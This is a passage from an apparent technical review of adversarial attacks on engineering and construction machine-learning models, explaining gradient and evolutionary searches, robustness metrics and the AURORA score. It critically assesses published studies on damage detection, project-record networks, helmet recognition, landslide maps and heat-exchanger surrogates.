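The cement reading goes up by 6 kg, the water reading goes down by 1.5 kg and the temperature reading goes up by 0.5 °C. The batch's predicted strength rises from 28.8 MPa to 30.3 MPa, and the contractor removes the props too early.

One step is enough here because the model is a weighted sum, but it can overshoot on a nonlinear model. Suppose the prediction rises with temperature only for the first 0.05 of the shift and then falls at the same rate. FGSM still moves temperature by the full 0.1, so the temperature change adds nothing and the prediction rises by only 1.1 MPa.

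The basic iterative method (BIM) recalculates the gradient after each of many small steps:

1. Start at the original input.
2. Take an FGSM step of size α, which is smaller than the budget.
3. Pull any input that has left the budget back to its edge.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

With four steps of 0.025, the basic iterative method (BIM) moves cement and water to their limits and leaves temperature at 0.05, where it raises the prediction most. The prediction rises by 1.3 MPa, the largest increase possible for this model within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works the same way but starts from a random point within the budget. Testers usually run it from several starting points because a gradient-based search can get stuck at a local maximum.

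### Searching without gradients

Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) estimates the gradient from predictions alone. It runs the model once with one input raised by a small amount h and once with that input lowered by h, then divides the difference between the two predictions by 2h. It repeats this for other inputs, then takes a step much as a gradient search would. A full estimate takes two predictions per input, which is 6 for the strength model and 3,280 for a vibration record with 1,640 numbers.

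ZOO often fails on decision trees. In the earlier example, the predicted strength drops from 6,000 to 5,400 psi at a water–cement ratio of 0.400. At a ratio of 0.397 with h = 0.001, both predictions are 6,000 psi, so the estimated slope is zero and gives the search no direction. With h = 0.005, the two ratios being compared are on opposite sides of the threshold, so the search detects the drop. Silva and colleagues ran ZOO against CatBoost, a model made of many trees, and it changed none of the predictions in 1,000 rows, while other attacks changed up to 89% of them.

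Differential evolution needs no slope at all. It keeps a population of candidate perturbations and improves them by combining them:

1. Fill the population with random perturbations within the budget.
2. For each candidate, pick three others, a, b and c, and form a new perturbation a + F(b − c), where F is a fixed number such as 0.5.
3. Swap some of its entries with those of the current candidate.
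4. Repair anything that breaks a budget or a constraint.
5. Keep whichever of the two makes the model's error larger.
6. Repeat for many generations.

For the strength model, let a = (0.05, −0.02, 0.04), b = (0.08, −0.06, 0.10) and c = (−0.02, 0.04, 0.02). With F = 0.5, the new perturbation is (0.10, −0.07, 0.08), which raises the prediction by 1.27 MPa, compared with 0.56 MPa for a. Because the method only compares predictions, it still works when the model's output jumps. If all the candidates lie on the same flat step, however, the comparisons cannot guide the search until a candidate crosses a threshold. The method also needs many predictions, about 3,000 per test case for 30 candidates over 100 generations.

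| Algorithm | What it needs | Use on tree models |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One gradient | Unsuitable, since the gradient is zero or undefined |
| BIM and PGD | A gradient at every step | Unsuitable, for the same reason |
| ZOO | Two predictions per input for each full gradient estimate | Unreliable, and depends on the size of h |
| Differential evolution | Often thousands of predictions | Suitable |

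Djilani and colleagues used a related evolutionary search to attack tree-based models. Their URL task contains legitimate and phishing web addresses. The attack reduced the share of positive cases that XGBoost, a widely used tree model, classified correctly from 97.4% to 16.3%. For a random forest, the share fell from 95.9% to 48.3%.

Another option is to train a neural network to imitate the tree model, attack the network with gradients and try the resulting inputs on the trees. Nassiri and colleagues did this with XGBoost, using an imitation that agreed with the original on about 98–99% of unperturbed rows. On records of network traffic from household devices, the inputs caused XGBoost to make errors 64.7% of the time when the largest perturbations were allowed, compared with 26.1% for random noise. The 64.7% figure is a lower bound on the model's weakness, because an attack aimed at the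 imitation will miss some thresholds in the original.

### The random baseline and the curve

The random baseline depends on how the tester draws the noise. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and a failure is a rise of more than 1 MPa in the strength model's prediction. FGSM always causes this failure. If the tester flips a coin to move each input up or down by the full 0.1, the failure occurs in one of the eight combinations, or 12.5% of the time. If the tester draws each shift uniformly from between −0.1 and 0.1, it occurs only about 2% of the time. Testers therefore have to report the kind of noise as well as its size.

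A search may test thousands of candidates per case, so comparing it with a single random draw is unfair if the aim is to learn what the algorithm contributed. In the strength model, 20 coin-toss draws already have a 93% chance of finding the failure. A single draw is the right comparison for seeing how much worse the change found by the search is than ordinary disturbance.

Nassiri and colleagues subtract the failure rate under random noise from the rate under attack. One of their models was TabICL, which receives labelled example rows along with each new row instead of training on the task. On one set of network records, the difference was 0.351 at a budget of 0.05 and only 0.006 at 0.50. It shrank because random noise made the model fail almost as often as the attack did at the larger budget, not because the attack had weakened. For an operator, this would be worse than a large difference,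 because noise can cause failures without an attacker.

A curve of failure rate against budget gives much more information than a single result. Take five batches of the invented concrete, all with true strengths below 30 MPa and with predictions of 29.7, 29.1, 28.5, 27.6 and 25.5 MPa. A budget of ε can raise each prediction by 15ε MPa, so the model fails on these batches at budgets of 0.02, 0.06, 0.10, 0.16 and 0.30, respectively. The attack success rate is therefore 20% at a budget of 0.05, 60% at 0.10, 80% at 0.20 and 100% at 0.30. At a budget of 0.10, a single coin-toss draw per batch would cause failures 15% of the time on average.

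Carlini and colleagues define a second measure of robustness, the smallest perturbation that causes a failure. The curve passes 50% at 0.10, so that is the median here. Testing at only one budget can miss a sudden rise in attack success. On one of He and colleagues' datasets, attack success jumped from the baseline to nearly 100% over a narrow range of budgets, so a test just below that range would have made the models look safe.

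### When the search finds nothing

A search can fail because the model is robust, or because the search was too short, had bad settings or followed a useless gradient. A failed search proves nothing about the inputs it did not try, so ruling out every perturbation requires a mathematical proof. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask testers to try as hard as they can to break their own model, and warn that standard attacks with default settings are not enough.

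The choice of search can greatly affect how robust a model appears. In Djilani and colleagues' tests on the phishing task, TabICL classified 96.7% of positive cases correctly on clean data and 82.9% under a gradient attack. Adding the evolutionary search, with the same budget, lowered the figure to 20.2%.

Gradients can mislead even when the model is easy to fool, a problem called gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues describe defences that cause it by altering the gradients without removing the harmful inputs. Rounding can also cause it by accident. If the software rounds the strength prediction to the nearest whole MPa, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged and the test finds no failure, even though the unrounded prediction can still move by the same 1.5 MPa.

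The choice of error measure can have the same effect. Squared error has a slope of zero where the prediction equals the reference answer. If a tester uses the model's original prediction as the reference, the gradient at the starting point is zero, and FGSM and BIM never change the input. Using a random start, as in PGD, or maximising the prediction directly avoids this.

Several checks can expose a weak search:

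- **Take more steps until the result stops changing.** For Djilani and colleagues, going from 5 to 20 gradient steps made little difference. Going from 50 to 200 generations of evolutionary search on the phishing task more than halved the share of cases that both of their foundation models still got right.
- **Use several algorithms, including one without gradients.** If a black-box search beats a white-box one, the gradient search is probably at fault. Roy and colleagues' heat-exchanger results, described earlier, fit this pattern.
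- **Increase the budget.** Every perturbation allowed at 0.1 is also allowed at 0.2, so the true worst case cannot improve. If the measured success rate falls, the search has failed.
- **Run the code on a known answer.** On the invented strength model with a budget of 0.1, any working search should get close to 1.5 MPa.

He and colleagues encountered the budget problem when they used BIM against a transformer (a type of neural network) adapted for tabular data. On a breast-cancer dataset, the attack's success rate fell from about 35% to nearly zero at the largest budget, and on another dataset it fell from 100% to about 40%. The drops disappeared when they cut the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20. The larger steps had probably skipped over inputs that would have fooled the model.

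These checks matter for the Confiance.ai procedure, in which the requirement counts as met when the measured deviation is within the limit. A weak adversarial search can miss perturbations that would push the deviation past the limit, so a model could pass without meeting the requirement.

### Strong attacks and plausible inputs

Engineers also need to know whether the failures could happen. He et al. tested five attacks on four kinds of model and eleven datasets, measuring how effective the attacks were and how plausible the altered inputs were. FGSM, BIM and PGD succeeded most consistently, but they changed nearly every numerical input, and on most datasets almost all of their altered inputs were statistical outliers. The other two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, look for a small change just large enough to alter the predicted label, and their altered inputs stayed closer to the original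 data. DeepFool gave the best balance of effectiveness and plausibility, while Carlini–Wagner often failed to fool the model.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM, BIM and PGD. In the benchmark, He and colleagues scaled every numerical column from 0 to 1 and gave these attacks a budget of 0.3, so they could shift each value by up to 30% of its full range. Unsurprisingly, the resulting inputs were outliers. With budgets based on instrument tolerances, the same algorithms would make far smaller changes, though they might also find fewer failures. The benchmark also included no tree models, so its ranking is weak evidence of how the attacks would perform on them.

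*CatBack* (2025), a paper on hidden triggers in tabular models, notes that researchers have no accepted way to calculate how noticeable a changed table entry is. Asking whether a person would see the change makes sense for a photograph, but for a concrete mix record it is more useful to judge plausibility by asking whether the scale, the clerk or the supplier could have produced the change.

### Scoring plausibility with AURORA

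AURORA, an open-source tool that Silva and colleagues introduced in November 2026, tries to build plausibility into the result. It runs up to five attacks on a classifier, measures how far the perturbed rows lie from the originals, and gives less weight to attacks that had to move them a long way. The distance combines the L2 distance for scaled numerical inputs with 2 for each category that changes, because one column goes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. AURORA compares it with

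threshold = 2C + the sum of the absolute medians of the numerical inputs,

where C is the number of categorical inputs.

An attack within the threshold keeps its full success rate. Beyond it, AURORA multiplies the rate by a factor that falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 as the distance grows to twice the threshold, and then continues towards zero. Invalid categories add extra distance once a sample is past the threshold. The final score is

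100 − (A + M + D) / 3,

where A is the adjusted rate at which attacks forced a chosen label, M is the adjusted share of predictions that changed, and D is the percentage loss in accuracy.

Silva and colleagues tested the CatBoost intrusion detector, which was 99.3% accurate on their 1,000 clean rows. Under attacks suited to tabular data, its AURORA score was 65 ("robust") when averaged over all attacks and 13 ("not robust") when based on the strongest ones. The average includes ZOO, an attack that found no adversarial examples. Without ZOO, the average would be about 53, so adding an ineffective attack makes the model look safer. The worst-case score avoids this problem and is the better one to report.

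The adjustment greatly reduces the influence of impossible samples, cutting the unconstrained attack's rate from 81.8% to 0.12%. But it does not apply to D, the loss in accuracy, so those samples still lower the score. The unconstrained attacks gave a worst-case score of 73, and nearly all of the 27 lost points came from D. One entry in the published results looks like a mistake, because its adjusted rate of 10.2% is higher than its raw rate of 9.4%, and the adjustment can only lower a rate.

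The threshold is too loose for many purposes, because it adds up an allowance for every input and lets the attack use the total on any of them. The intrusion detector has two categorical inputs, the network protocol and the state of the connection, which contribute 4 to a threshold of about 4.05. One attack received no penalty even though its median distance was 4.0, which suggests that a typical successful sample had changed both categories.

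Numerical inputs can make the threshold looser still. Suppose a strength model has nine inputs scaled from 0 to 1, each with a median of 0.5, which gives a threshold of 4.5. Moving all nine from one end of their range to the other gives an L2 distance of only √9 = 3, so a change from any mix to any other would pass as plausible. If the engineer standardises the inputs instead, their medians are usually close to zero and the threshold almost vanishes, so even a calibration error could incur a penalty. The threshold should be based on the typical error in each input rather than its median.

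A stricter test would check each input against its own tolerance, then check the constraints that link inputs. Silva and colleagues list dependencies between features as possible future work. Their case study offers little evidence about engineering models because it covers network intrusion, and its two numerical inputs contributed less than 0.1 to the threshold. In a model of concrete strength or engine life, the numerical inputs would determine nearly all of the threshold.

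## Experiments on civil engineering and construction models

Researchers have run adversarial tests on a structural damage detector, networks that help manage construction projects, a helmet classifier and landslide maps. All of these models did worse under attack, though some only slightly. The studies vary widely in how much they tested and how fully they describe the changes they made.

### Hiding damage in a laboratory frame

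The Los Alamos frame that Champneys and colleagues used simulates damage with a bumper between its second and third storeys, which makes contact and disturbs the motion if the storeys sway far enough relative to each other. The gap before contact ranges from 0.20 mm down to 0.05 mm, and a smaller gap counts as worse damage. Of the nine "undamaged" states, two have an extra 1.2 kg mass and six have columns with 87.5% less stiffness, to imitate changes in a structure's environment and use. The classifier therefore has to treat only the bumper's effect as damage and disregard some large changes of other kinds.

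The laboratory made 50 recordings in each of the 17 states. Champneys and colleagues cut each one in half, which gave 1,700 examples of 12.8 seconds. They don't report whether they kept both halves of each recording together when they split the data into training and test sets, so the test accuracy of 98.6% may be slightly too high. Their classifier is very small, with a single hidden layer of 16 nodes. They tried sizes from 1 to 100 nodes and kept the simplest network with the best validation accuracy.

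Instead of searching for a new perturbation for each record, they trained a second neural network to do the altering. It takes in a vibration record and puts out a changed one. They trained it in two stages:

1. The altering network learned to copy the classifier's training records.
2. Champneys and colleagues connected its output to the classifier and trained it further. The target label was "normal condition" for every damaged record and the worst damage, a gap of 0.05 mm, for every undamaged one.

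The second stage used the classifier's gradients, so this was a white-box attack. It minimised

error against the target label + λ × mean squared change to the record,

with λ set to 1. They then passed the 500 test records, which the altering network had never seen, through it. The classifier labelled 99.58% of the damaged records as undamaged and 100% of the undamaged records as damaged. Only one damaged record, out of roughly 240, still got a damage label. An attacker who had installed such a network could alter new records as they arrived, with no further search.

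The experiment set no perturbation budget. The formula only penalises large changes, and with a λ of 1 the penalty is fairly small. If the classifier gives the target label a probability of 1%, the usual error measure, cross-entropy, is −ln 0.01 = 4.6, and it falls to almost zero if the probability rises to 99%. Shifting all 1,640 standardised numbers by a full standard deviation would add only 1 to the total, so training could settle on even that shift if no smaller one worked. The actual changes were probably much smaller, but the paper does not report their size. It also has no random baseline.

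Champneys and colleagues checked the altered records by eye, plotting each one beside records from its true class and from the target class. They accepted a record if it looked more like its true class. Undamaged records that the classifier mislabelled as damaged after the alteration were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Damaged records mislabelled as undamaged differed more visibly, mainly in how much the signal fluctuated.

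That difference matters because, according to the same paper, damage progression is clearest in the variance at higher frequencies. The altering network may have hidden the damage partly by removing real evidence of it. If so, some of the error would be propagated input error, and even an exact model might have missed the damage. Another result in the paper suggests that the lost variance does not fully explain the error. When a separate network compressed and rebuilt the records, they lost some of the same high-frequency variance, yet the classifier labelled them about as well as before.

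A black-box version of the attack used the compression network to reduce each record to ten numbers. A differential evolution search then looked for a single transformation of those numbers, with 110 adjustable values, that would produce the wrong labels once the network had rebuilt the records. The classifier again mislabelled almost every record, but this is weaker evidence of a fault in the classifier because the altered records resembled the target class. An engineer looking at the plots would probably have agreed with the classifier. An attack that turns a record of a damaged frame into a convincing record of a sound one has falsified the data, and a better classifier would not necessarily help.

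Champneys and colleagues also gave the black-box attacker training examples and their labels, although they define such an attacker as someone without the training data. The search ran 10 times, with 100 candidates over 100 rounds each time, for a total of about 100,000 transformations. If it scored each one on the whole training set, as the published formula implies, it needed roughly 100 million predictions. The paper cites the argument that a limit on queries easily defeats black-box attacks that need many thousands of them.

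A variant that altered one record at a time did better. With λ raised to 40 or 80, it produced a few records that the classifier mislabeled even though they still looked like their true class. Champneys and colleagues picked these from a large group and correctly point out that an attacker could do the same. A single missed case of damage can be serious, but hand-picked examples don't show how often the attack succeeds.

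Both versions changed the processed frequency data and left the accelerometer signals alone. An intruder inside the monitoring software could make such changes directly. Someone feeding false signals to the accelerometers would have to find signals that turn into the altered data after processing, and the experiment did not test whether such signals exist. *Enhancing robustness of data-driven SHM models* (2024) later used retraining to try to make monitoring models less vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

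### Construction project records

A graph network predicts something about an activity from the activity's own record and from the records linked to it. *Evaluating the Resilience of Graph Neural Network Architectures*, published in April 2026, compared four such networks on 267,763 activity records. It reports their performance as F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of the real positives that it finds. F1 is

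2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose 80 activities finish late, and a model flags 50 as late, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62. The lower of precision and recall has more influence on F1, so a model can't get a high F1 by flagging everything.

One of the four networks was gated, meaning it learned how much to update each activity's internal state when information arrived from linked activities. It performed best of the four when the researchers corrupted the training data. Flipping the labels did the most damage, and even then its F1 stayed above 75% on every dataset. But when the researchers trained the networks on clean data and then used FGSM to perturb their inputs, the gated network's average F1 fell from 88% to between 5% and 15%, while the other three scored about 55–57%.

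The researchers attribute both results to the gates, which protect the network from poisoned information but also give it smooth gradients that FGSM can exploit. If they are right about the gradients, the other three networks may be less robust than they appear, because a one-step attack such as FGSM can miss nearby harmful inputs when a model's gradients are uneven. The abstract doesn't mention an attack with many steps or one that uses no gradients, either of which would show whether those three networks are really more robust.

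The public abstract also leaves out the perturbation budget and any constraints on the altered records. An unconstrained FGSM step could produce an activity that finishes before it starts, or one with a fractional value for its trade. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether the collapse came from changes about the size of a typing error or from records that no project could generate.

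The abstract gives no F1 on unaltered data for the three other networks, so their 55–57% could be a small drop or a large one. It also doesn't specify what the networks predict, which makes the gated network's 5–15% hard to interpret. If the task has two equally common classes, random guessing scores about 50%, and an F1 that low means the attack pushed the network to the wrong answer nearly every time. With a dozen classes, guessing would score below 10%, so the same F1 could be close to chance.

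In January, the same three researchers had published a related comparison that added time as a factor, *Spatio-temporal data fusion for adversarially resilient graph neural networks* (Mostofi, Toğan and Tokdemir, 2026). They combined a graph convolutional network (GCN), which pools information from linked records, with a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads records in sequence. The two versions they built, RNN-GCN and GCN-RNN, were both more accurate on unaltered data than two networks that used only the links, which scored 71% each.

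| Network | Accuracy on unaltered data | After label flipping in training | Under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN-GCN | 81% | 73% | 57% |
| GCN-RNN | 75% | 69% | 26% |

RNN-GCN and GCN-RNN are six points apart on unaltered data and 31 points apart under FGSM. Mostofi and colleagues conclude that models using time are inherently vulnerable to gradient-based attacks. Their abstract doesn't establish that, because it gives no FGSM results for the two networks that don't use time. The large difference between RNN-GCN and GCN-RNN under FGSM suggests that how a network combines time and links matters at least as much as whether it uses time.

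The abstract also reports that "feature perturbation" did little harm. This result would provide the missing random baseline only if the researchers perturbed the inputs to the trained model by as much as FGSM did. In the April study, feature changes are among the poisoning attacks, which alter training data. FGSM did more harm than flipped labels in both studies, but that ranking depends partly on how many labels the researchers flipped and how far they let FGSM move the inputs.

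### A helmet photograph

Wen and AbouRizk (2024), in *Interpretation Conflict in Helmet Recognition under Adversarial Attack*, tested a single photograph of a safety helmet from the internet. They further trained SqueezeNet, a small network already trained to recognise many kinds of object, on 200 helmet pictures to recognise a "safety helmet". They then applied FGSM to the photograph with increasing strength until the label changed. At higher strengths, the network classified the helmet as a pencil sharpener, wool, a mitten and a dishrag.

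An attack success rate is not meaningful for one photograph, and the attack had no perturbation budget because its strength had no upper limit. Wen and AbouRizk present the relation between attack strength and disagreement between the network and a person as a main finding. They measure this disagreement by cross-entropy, which here is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to "safety helmet". It rises from 0.11 to 2.30 as p falls from 0.9 to 0.1. FGSM is designed to increase this quantity, so a rise mainly confirms that the attack worked.

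The task also differs from the one on a building site. A site system has to find each person in a wide view and choose between "helmet" and "no helmet", so it could not output a label like "pencil sharpener". An attack on SqueezeNet succeeds if it produces any of the many wrong labels, which is probably easier than forcing a particular one. The simulation also tested only a failure to recognise a helmet, which on site would cause a false alarm. Wen and AbouRizk did not test the more dangerous error of detecting a helmet on a bare head.

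They suggest that logos, stickers, graffiti, dirt and poor light could have the same effect as their computed perturbation. The simulation gives little support for this, since FGSM, unlike a sticker, adjusts every pixel by a calculated amount. They also write that helmets proved more vulnerable than vests and shoes in extensive experiments, without giving figures. They acknowledge that their pictures came from the internet, not from building sites, and that the result may not carry over to other models.

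Most published helmet detectors have a reported accuracy above 90%. Wen and AbouRizk write in their introduction that when they tried to reproduce such results with published algorithms and public site images, they found the accuracy unsatisfactory even without an attack. This may matter more to a site manager, but they give no number for it either.

### Landslide maps

A landslide susceptibility map shows where the ground is most likely to fail, and planners can use it to decide where to build or investigate further. *Evaluating Robustness of Landslide Susceptibility Mapping Models* (2026) compared two tree models, a random forest and XGBoost, and describes itself as the first study to use adversarial methods to evaluate the robustness of such maps. It measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen landslide site a higher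 risk score than a randomly chosen stable one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

On unaltered data, the random forest had an AUC of 0.9372 and XGBoost had 0.9000. When the researchers attacked both models with ZOO, the random forest's AUC fell by 8.31% and XGBoost's by 0.97%. This left XGBoost ahead at about 0.89, with the random forest at 0.85 or 0.86, depending on whether the drops are percentage points or percentages of the original AUC. A planner who chose the model with the higher AUC on unaltered data would therefore have chosen the one that did worse under attack.

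However, ZOO often fails on tree models, as it did on CatBoost, so XGBoost's small loss could mean that the model is robust or that the search failed. XGBoost did much worse than the random forest under Djilani and colleagues' evolutionary search on phishing data. Phishing and landslides are different problems, but XGBoost is not always the more robust of the two models.

The landslide study also used formal verification, which partly answers this objection. This method calculates limits on what any perturbation within a budget could do, so it does not depend on a search finding the right input. Its two measures also favoured XGBoost, which makes the ranking more credible than the ZOO result alone would, although the abstract gives neither the values nor the budget.

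The abstract cites uncertainty in landslide inventories, sampling and the choice of input factors as the reason for the test. An attack on a finished model does not test most of these. If an inventory omits old landslides, the model learns from wrong labels, which is closer to poisoning. To test for that, researchers would have to remove or relabel some recorded landslides, retrain the model and see how the map changes.

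### Construction models without a published test

A search of the literature found no adversarial test of a model that predicts concrete strength, tunnelling machine performance, excavation behaviour or site accidents. Such tests may exist in company reports or under another name, such as sensitivity analysis. Other work uses attacks for purposes besides testing robustness. *Attack-inspired Calibration Loss for Calibrating Crack Recognition* (2025), for example, attacks a crack-recognition model to estimate how likely each of its answers is to be correct, then uses these estimates in training to make the model's stated confidence more accurate.

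It is hard to predict from the existing results how these untested models would respond to an attack. A model that predicts concrete strength from the mix has far fewer inputs than one that uses a vibration record, so it is probably harder to attack, though perhaps not if it is a tree model with a threshold close to the mix being tested. Concrete would be one of the easier subjects to test because public data exist, scales and moisture meters have known tolerances, and an engineer can cast and crush a cylinder of the altered mix to get a reference strength.

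Tunnelling models are probably more exposed, because they often forecast a machine's next readings from a series of recent ones, such as thrust, torque and speed of advance. Ten sensors over 30 time steps would give 300 inputs. In a weighted sum with equal weights, a change chosen by search could then move the forecast about 17 times as far as a random change of the same size. A realistic test would also have to keep related readings consistent, since a machine's torque and thrust depend on the same ground. For an excavation, testers may be able to check the altered input with a simulation of the soil, as Roy and colleagues did for viscous flow.

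Accident models are harder to test. Many of their inputs are categories, such as the trade, the task or the weather, so a perturbation budget would limit how many entries may change instead of how far each may move. The correct answer is also uncertain, because a model may be right to rate a shift as dangerous even if nobody gets hurt. A tester could at least change details that should not matter, such as the spelling of a subcontractor's name, and check whether the predicted risk changes.

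### Recorded data and digital changes

| Study | Data attacked | Result | Budget | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champneys and colleagues | 500 laboratory vibration records | 99.58% of damaged records labelled undamaged | None, only a penalty on large changes | None |
| *Evaluating the Resilience of Graph Neural Network Architectures* | Project activity records | F1 of 5–15% for the gated network, 55–57% for the others | Not in the abstract | Not in the abstract |
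| Mostofi and colleagues | Construction progress records | Accuracy of 57% and 26% | Not in the abstract | Not in the abstract |
| Wen and AbouRizk | One photograph | "Safety helmet" became "pencil sharpener" | None, strength raised until the label changed | None |
| *Evaluating Robustness of Landslide Susceptibility Mapping Models* | Landslide mapping data | AUC down 8.31% and 0.97% | Not in the abstract | Not in the abstract |

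In all five studies, the researchers changed stored data. The Los Alamos study used a real frame, but its recordings already existed and nobody sent a false signal to an accelerometer. The results therefore show that these models can give wrong answers when data is altered, but not how easily someone could get altered data into a working system.

None of the studies reports an effect on a decision or on a structure. A missed damage label does harm if an engineer cancels an inspection because of it, but much less if inspectors visit every year anyway. A wrong delay forecast costs money if a manager moves a crew because of it. An error in helmet detection matters less if a supervisor at the gate can see whether workers are wearing helmets. To measure these effects, researchers would have to show altered and unaltered predictions to the people who use them and record their decisions.

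## Experiments on machines and process plant

Roy and colleagues ran the same attack on four surrogate designs in their March 2026 study of a simulated heat exchanger. They report a perturbation budget and a random baseline, which most of the construction tests lacked. Smaller studies cover aircraft engines, chemical plant and water treatment. All of them used recorded or simulated data.

### A heat exchanger with 102 inputs

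In the simulation, fluid flows along a rectangular channel and picks up heat from the wall. A surrogate takes the fluid's velocity and temperature at the inlet, plus the heat flux (the heat entering per square metre) at 100 points along the wall. It predicts the pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 points in about two milliseconds. Roy and colleagues ran 1,546 simulations and kept 310 for testing. The four surrogates had errors of 1.3–1.5% on these test cases when the inputs were unperturbed.

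The attack was a differential evolution search that could change up to 1, 3, 5 or 10 inputs. It replaced each chosen reading with a value within one standard deviation of the mean in the training data. An attack succeeded if the prediction moved by more than a threshold, usually 30% of the L2 norm of the original prediction.

This budget limits the new value but not the size of the change. Inlet velocities in the data range from 4.0 to 5.0 m/s, and the search could set them anywhere from 4.25 to 4.77 m/s. An inlet velocity of 4.0 m/s could therefore change by 0.77 m/s, nearly three standard deviations.

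The table gives the share of test cases in which the prediction moved by more than 30%.

| Surrogate | 1 input | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | Random, 3 inputs | Random, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-DeepONet | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| NOMAD | 8.6% | 22.6% | 47.7% | 62.3% | 0% | 1.6% |
| MIMONet | 9.4% | 13.1% | 22.6% | 36.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% | 25.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% | 1.9% | 8.7% |

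With three inputs changed, the search succeeded almost every time on S-DeepONet and in 13–25% of cases on the other three surrogates. All four were about equally accurate on clean inputs, so clean accuracy could not have predicted this gap. Chance in the search does not explain it either, because when Roy and colleagues repeated the searches from five random starts, the success rates had a standard deviation of at most 2.8 percentage points.

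### Why the four surrogates differ

S-DeepONet feeds the heat-flux values one at a time into a recurrent network and keeps only the network's final state, so the last few values have the most influence. The search found these values without access to the model's internals. The correlation between the model's sensitivity to a flux value and how often the search selected that value was 0.99.

POD-DeepONet builds each field by adding up 32 fixed patterns taken from the training simulations, and almost all of its sensitivity is to a single input. Once the search has changed that input, changing others barely raises the success rate. MIMONet and NOMAD are sensitive to many inputs, and their success rates rise steadily as the search is allowed to change more of them.

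The effective perturbation dimension, the measure of concentration described earlier, puts numbers on this.

| Surrogate | Effective perturbation dimension | Mean sensitivity per input | Combined sensitivity (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.0003 | 0.030 |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.0008 | 0.039 |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 0.0022 | 0.040 |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 0.0023 | 0.042 |

Roy and colleagues attribute POD-DeepONet's resistance partly to the low magnitude of its sensitivities, because their mean is far below that of MIMONet and NOMAD. But that mean covers all 102 inputs, and POD-DeepONet has practically no sensitivity to 100 of them. The paper's theorem instead uses the L2 norm of the sensitivities, which is 102 times the mean, divided by the square root of the effective dimension. On this measure, shown in the last column, POD-DeepONet is only about a quarter below the others, so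 magnitude explains much less than the paper suggests.

Concentration explains more. By this measure, POD-DeepONet should be the easiest to attack through one input, which it was, and S-DeepONet should become much easier to attack through three or four. The fixed patterns may account for the rest, since they limit how far POD-DeepONet's output can stray. Neither measure explains why NOMAD did so much worse than MIMONet with ten inputs. Roy and colleagues suggest the cause is that NOMAD multiplies its encoding of the inputs by its encoding of each position.

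The 100 inputs that POD-DeepONet does not respond to are the heat-flux readings. It still predicts all three velocity components to within 2%, so heat flux probably has little effect on the flow in these simulations, although the model could be missing real changes in the flow. If heat flux does have little effect, S-DeepONet should not respond strongly to a few flux readings.

### How much of the change was an error

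The study does not describe any simulation of the altered inputs. It measures error from each surrogate's own clean prediction, so some of the error in a "successful" attack may reflect a real change in the flow.

This matters most for inlet velocity. In the examples that Roy and colleagues plot for MIMONet and NOMAD, the attack raises inlet velocity from about 4.5 to 4.8 m/s. Dynamic pressure varies with the square of velocity, so this change alone raises it by about 14%, and a change from 4.0 to 4.77 m/s would raise it by 42%. An exact solver would also predict a different pressure in these cases, so part of the change in the model's prediction is correct, or is propagated input error if the reading is false. Every successful one-input attack on MIMONet, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet changed the inlet velocity or temperature, so the one-input results are the hardest to interpret.

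The S-DeepONet result is much better evidence of model error. About half of the successful three-input attacks on this model changed only heat flux, and they moved the prediction by 43% on average. Altering three points could add at most about 6% to the total heat in a typical profile, and POD-DeepONet's accuracy suggests that even much larger changes in heat barely alter the velocities. In their follow-up paper on defences, Roy and colleagues illustrate the problem with a true solution that stays nearly the same while the prediction diverges. This seems right for the flux attacks, but not for attacks that increase the inlet speed.

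The altered flux profiles also look unlike the training data, in which every profile is half a sine wave that falls to zero at both ends of the wall. The attacks on S-DeepONet mostly targeted the last few points, where the search could only insert values of 6,285 W/m² or more. A single spike like this takes a profile outside the convex hull of the training data (the set of all weighted averages of training examples), contrary to what Roy and colleagues argue, because averaging half sine waves of different heights gives another half sine wave. Their estimate of the Mahalanobis distance also wrongly treats the readings as independent, when in the training data they rise and fall together. A plant could probably catch these attacks by comparing each flux reading with its neighbours.

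Checking the output would also help. A common alarm rule, which flags outputs more than three standard deviations from normal, flagged none of the successful one-input attacks but all of the successful three-input attacks on S-DeepONet. The 94.5% therefore consists of wrong predictions that this rule should have caught, although the paper's abstract describes the failures as completely undetectable by standard validation metrics.

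The comparison with the clean error of 1.5% has a different problem, because the two errors seem to use different scales. Pressures in the training data range from 98,450 to 102,380 Pa. In pascals, the average pressure errors of 51–73% in successful attacks would mean predictions were off by more than 50,000 Pa. These errors make sense only on the surrogates' internal scale, which maps the 3,930 Pa range to values from −1 to 1. According to the paper, the clean errors are in physical units, where a pressure error of 0.8% is about 800 Pa, or a fifth of the range.

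The clean error on the internal scale must be much larger than 1.5%. The surrogates' mean squared error on validation data was 0.012–0.014, which gives a root mean squared error of about 0.11. Values on the internal scale are no larger than about 1, so the relative error is at least 11%. The worst attacks, which moved predictions by 37–63%, would then be up to six times as large as the clean error, not 25 to 42 times as the paper reports. That is still a serious loss of accuracy, but the results at a 10% threshold are uninformative because the threshold is smaller than the clean error.

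The paper also describes attacks that displace hot spots and hide unsafe temperatures. The four surrogates predict pressure and velocity, not temperature, so the experiment cannot support that claim.

### Missed failures and the random baseline

At a threshold of 20%, the attack on POD-DeepONet succeeded in 73.6% of cases when it could change three inputs, but only 71.9% when it could change five or ten. Allowing more changes cannot lower the true success rate, so the searches with five or ten inputs must have missed failures in about five of the 310 cases.

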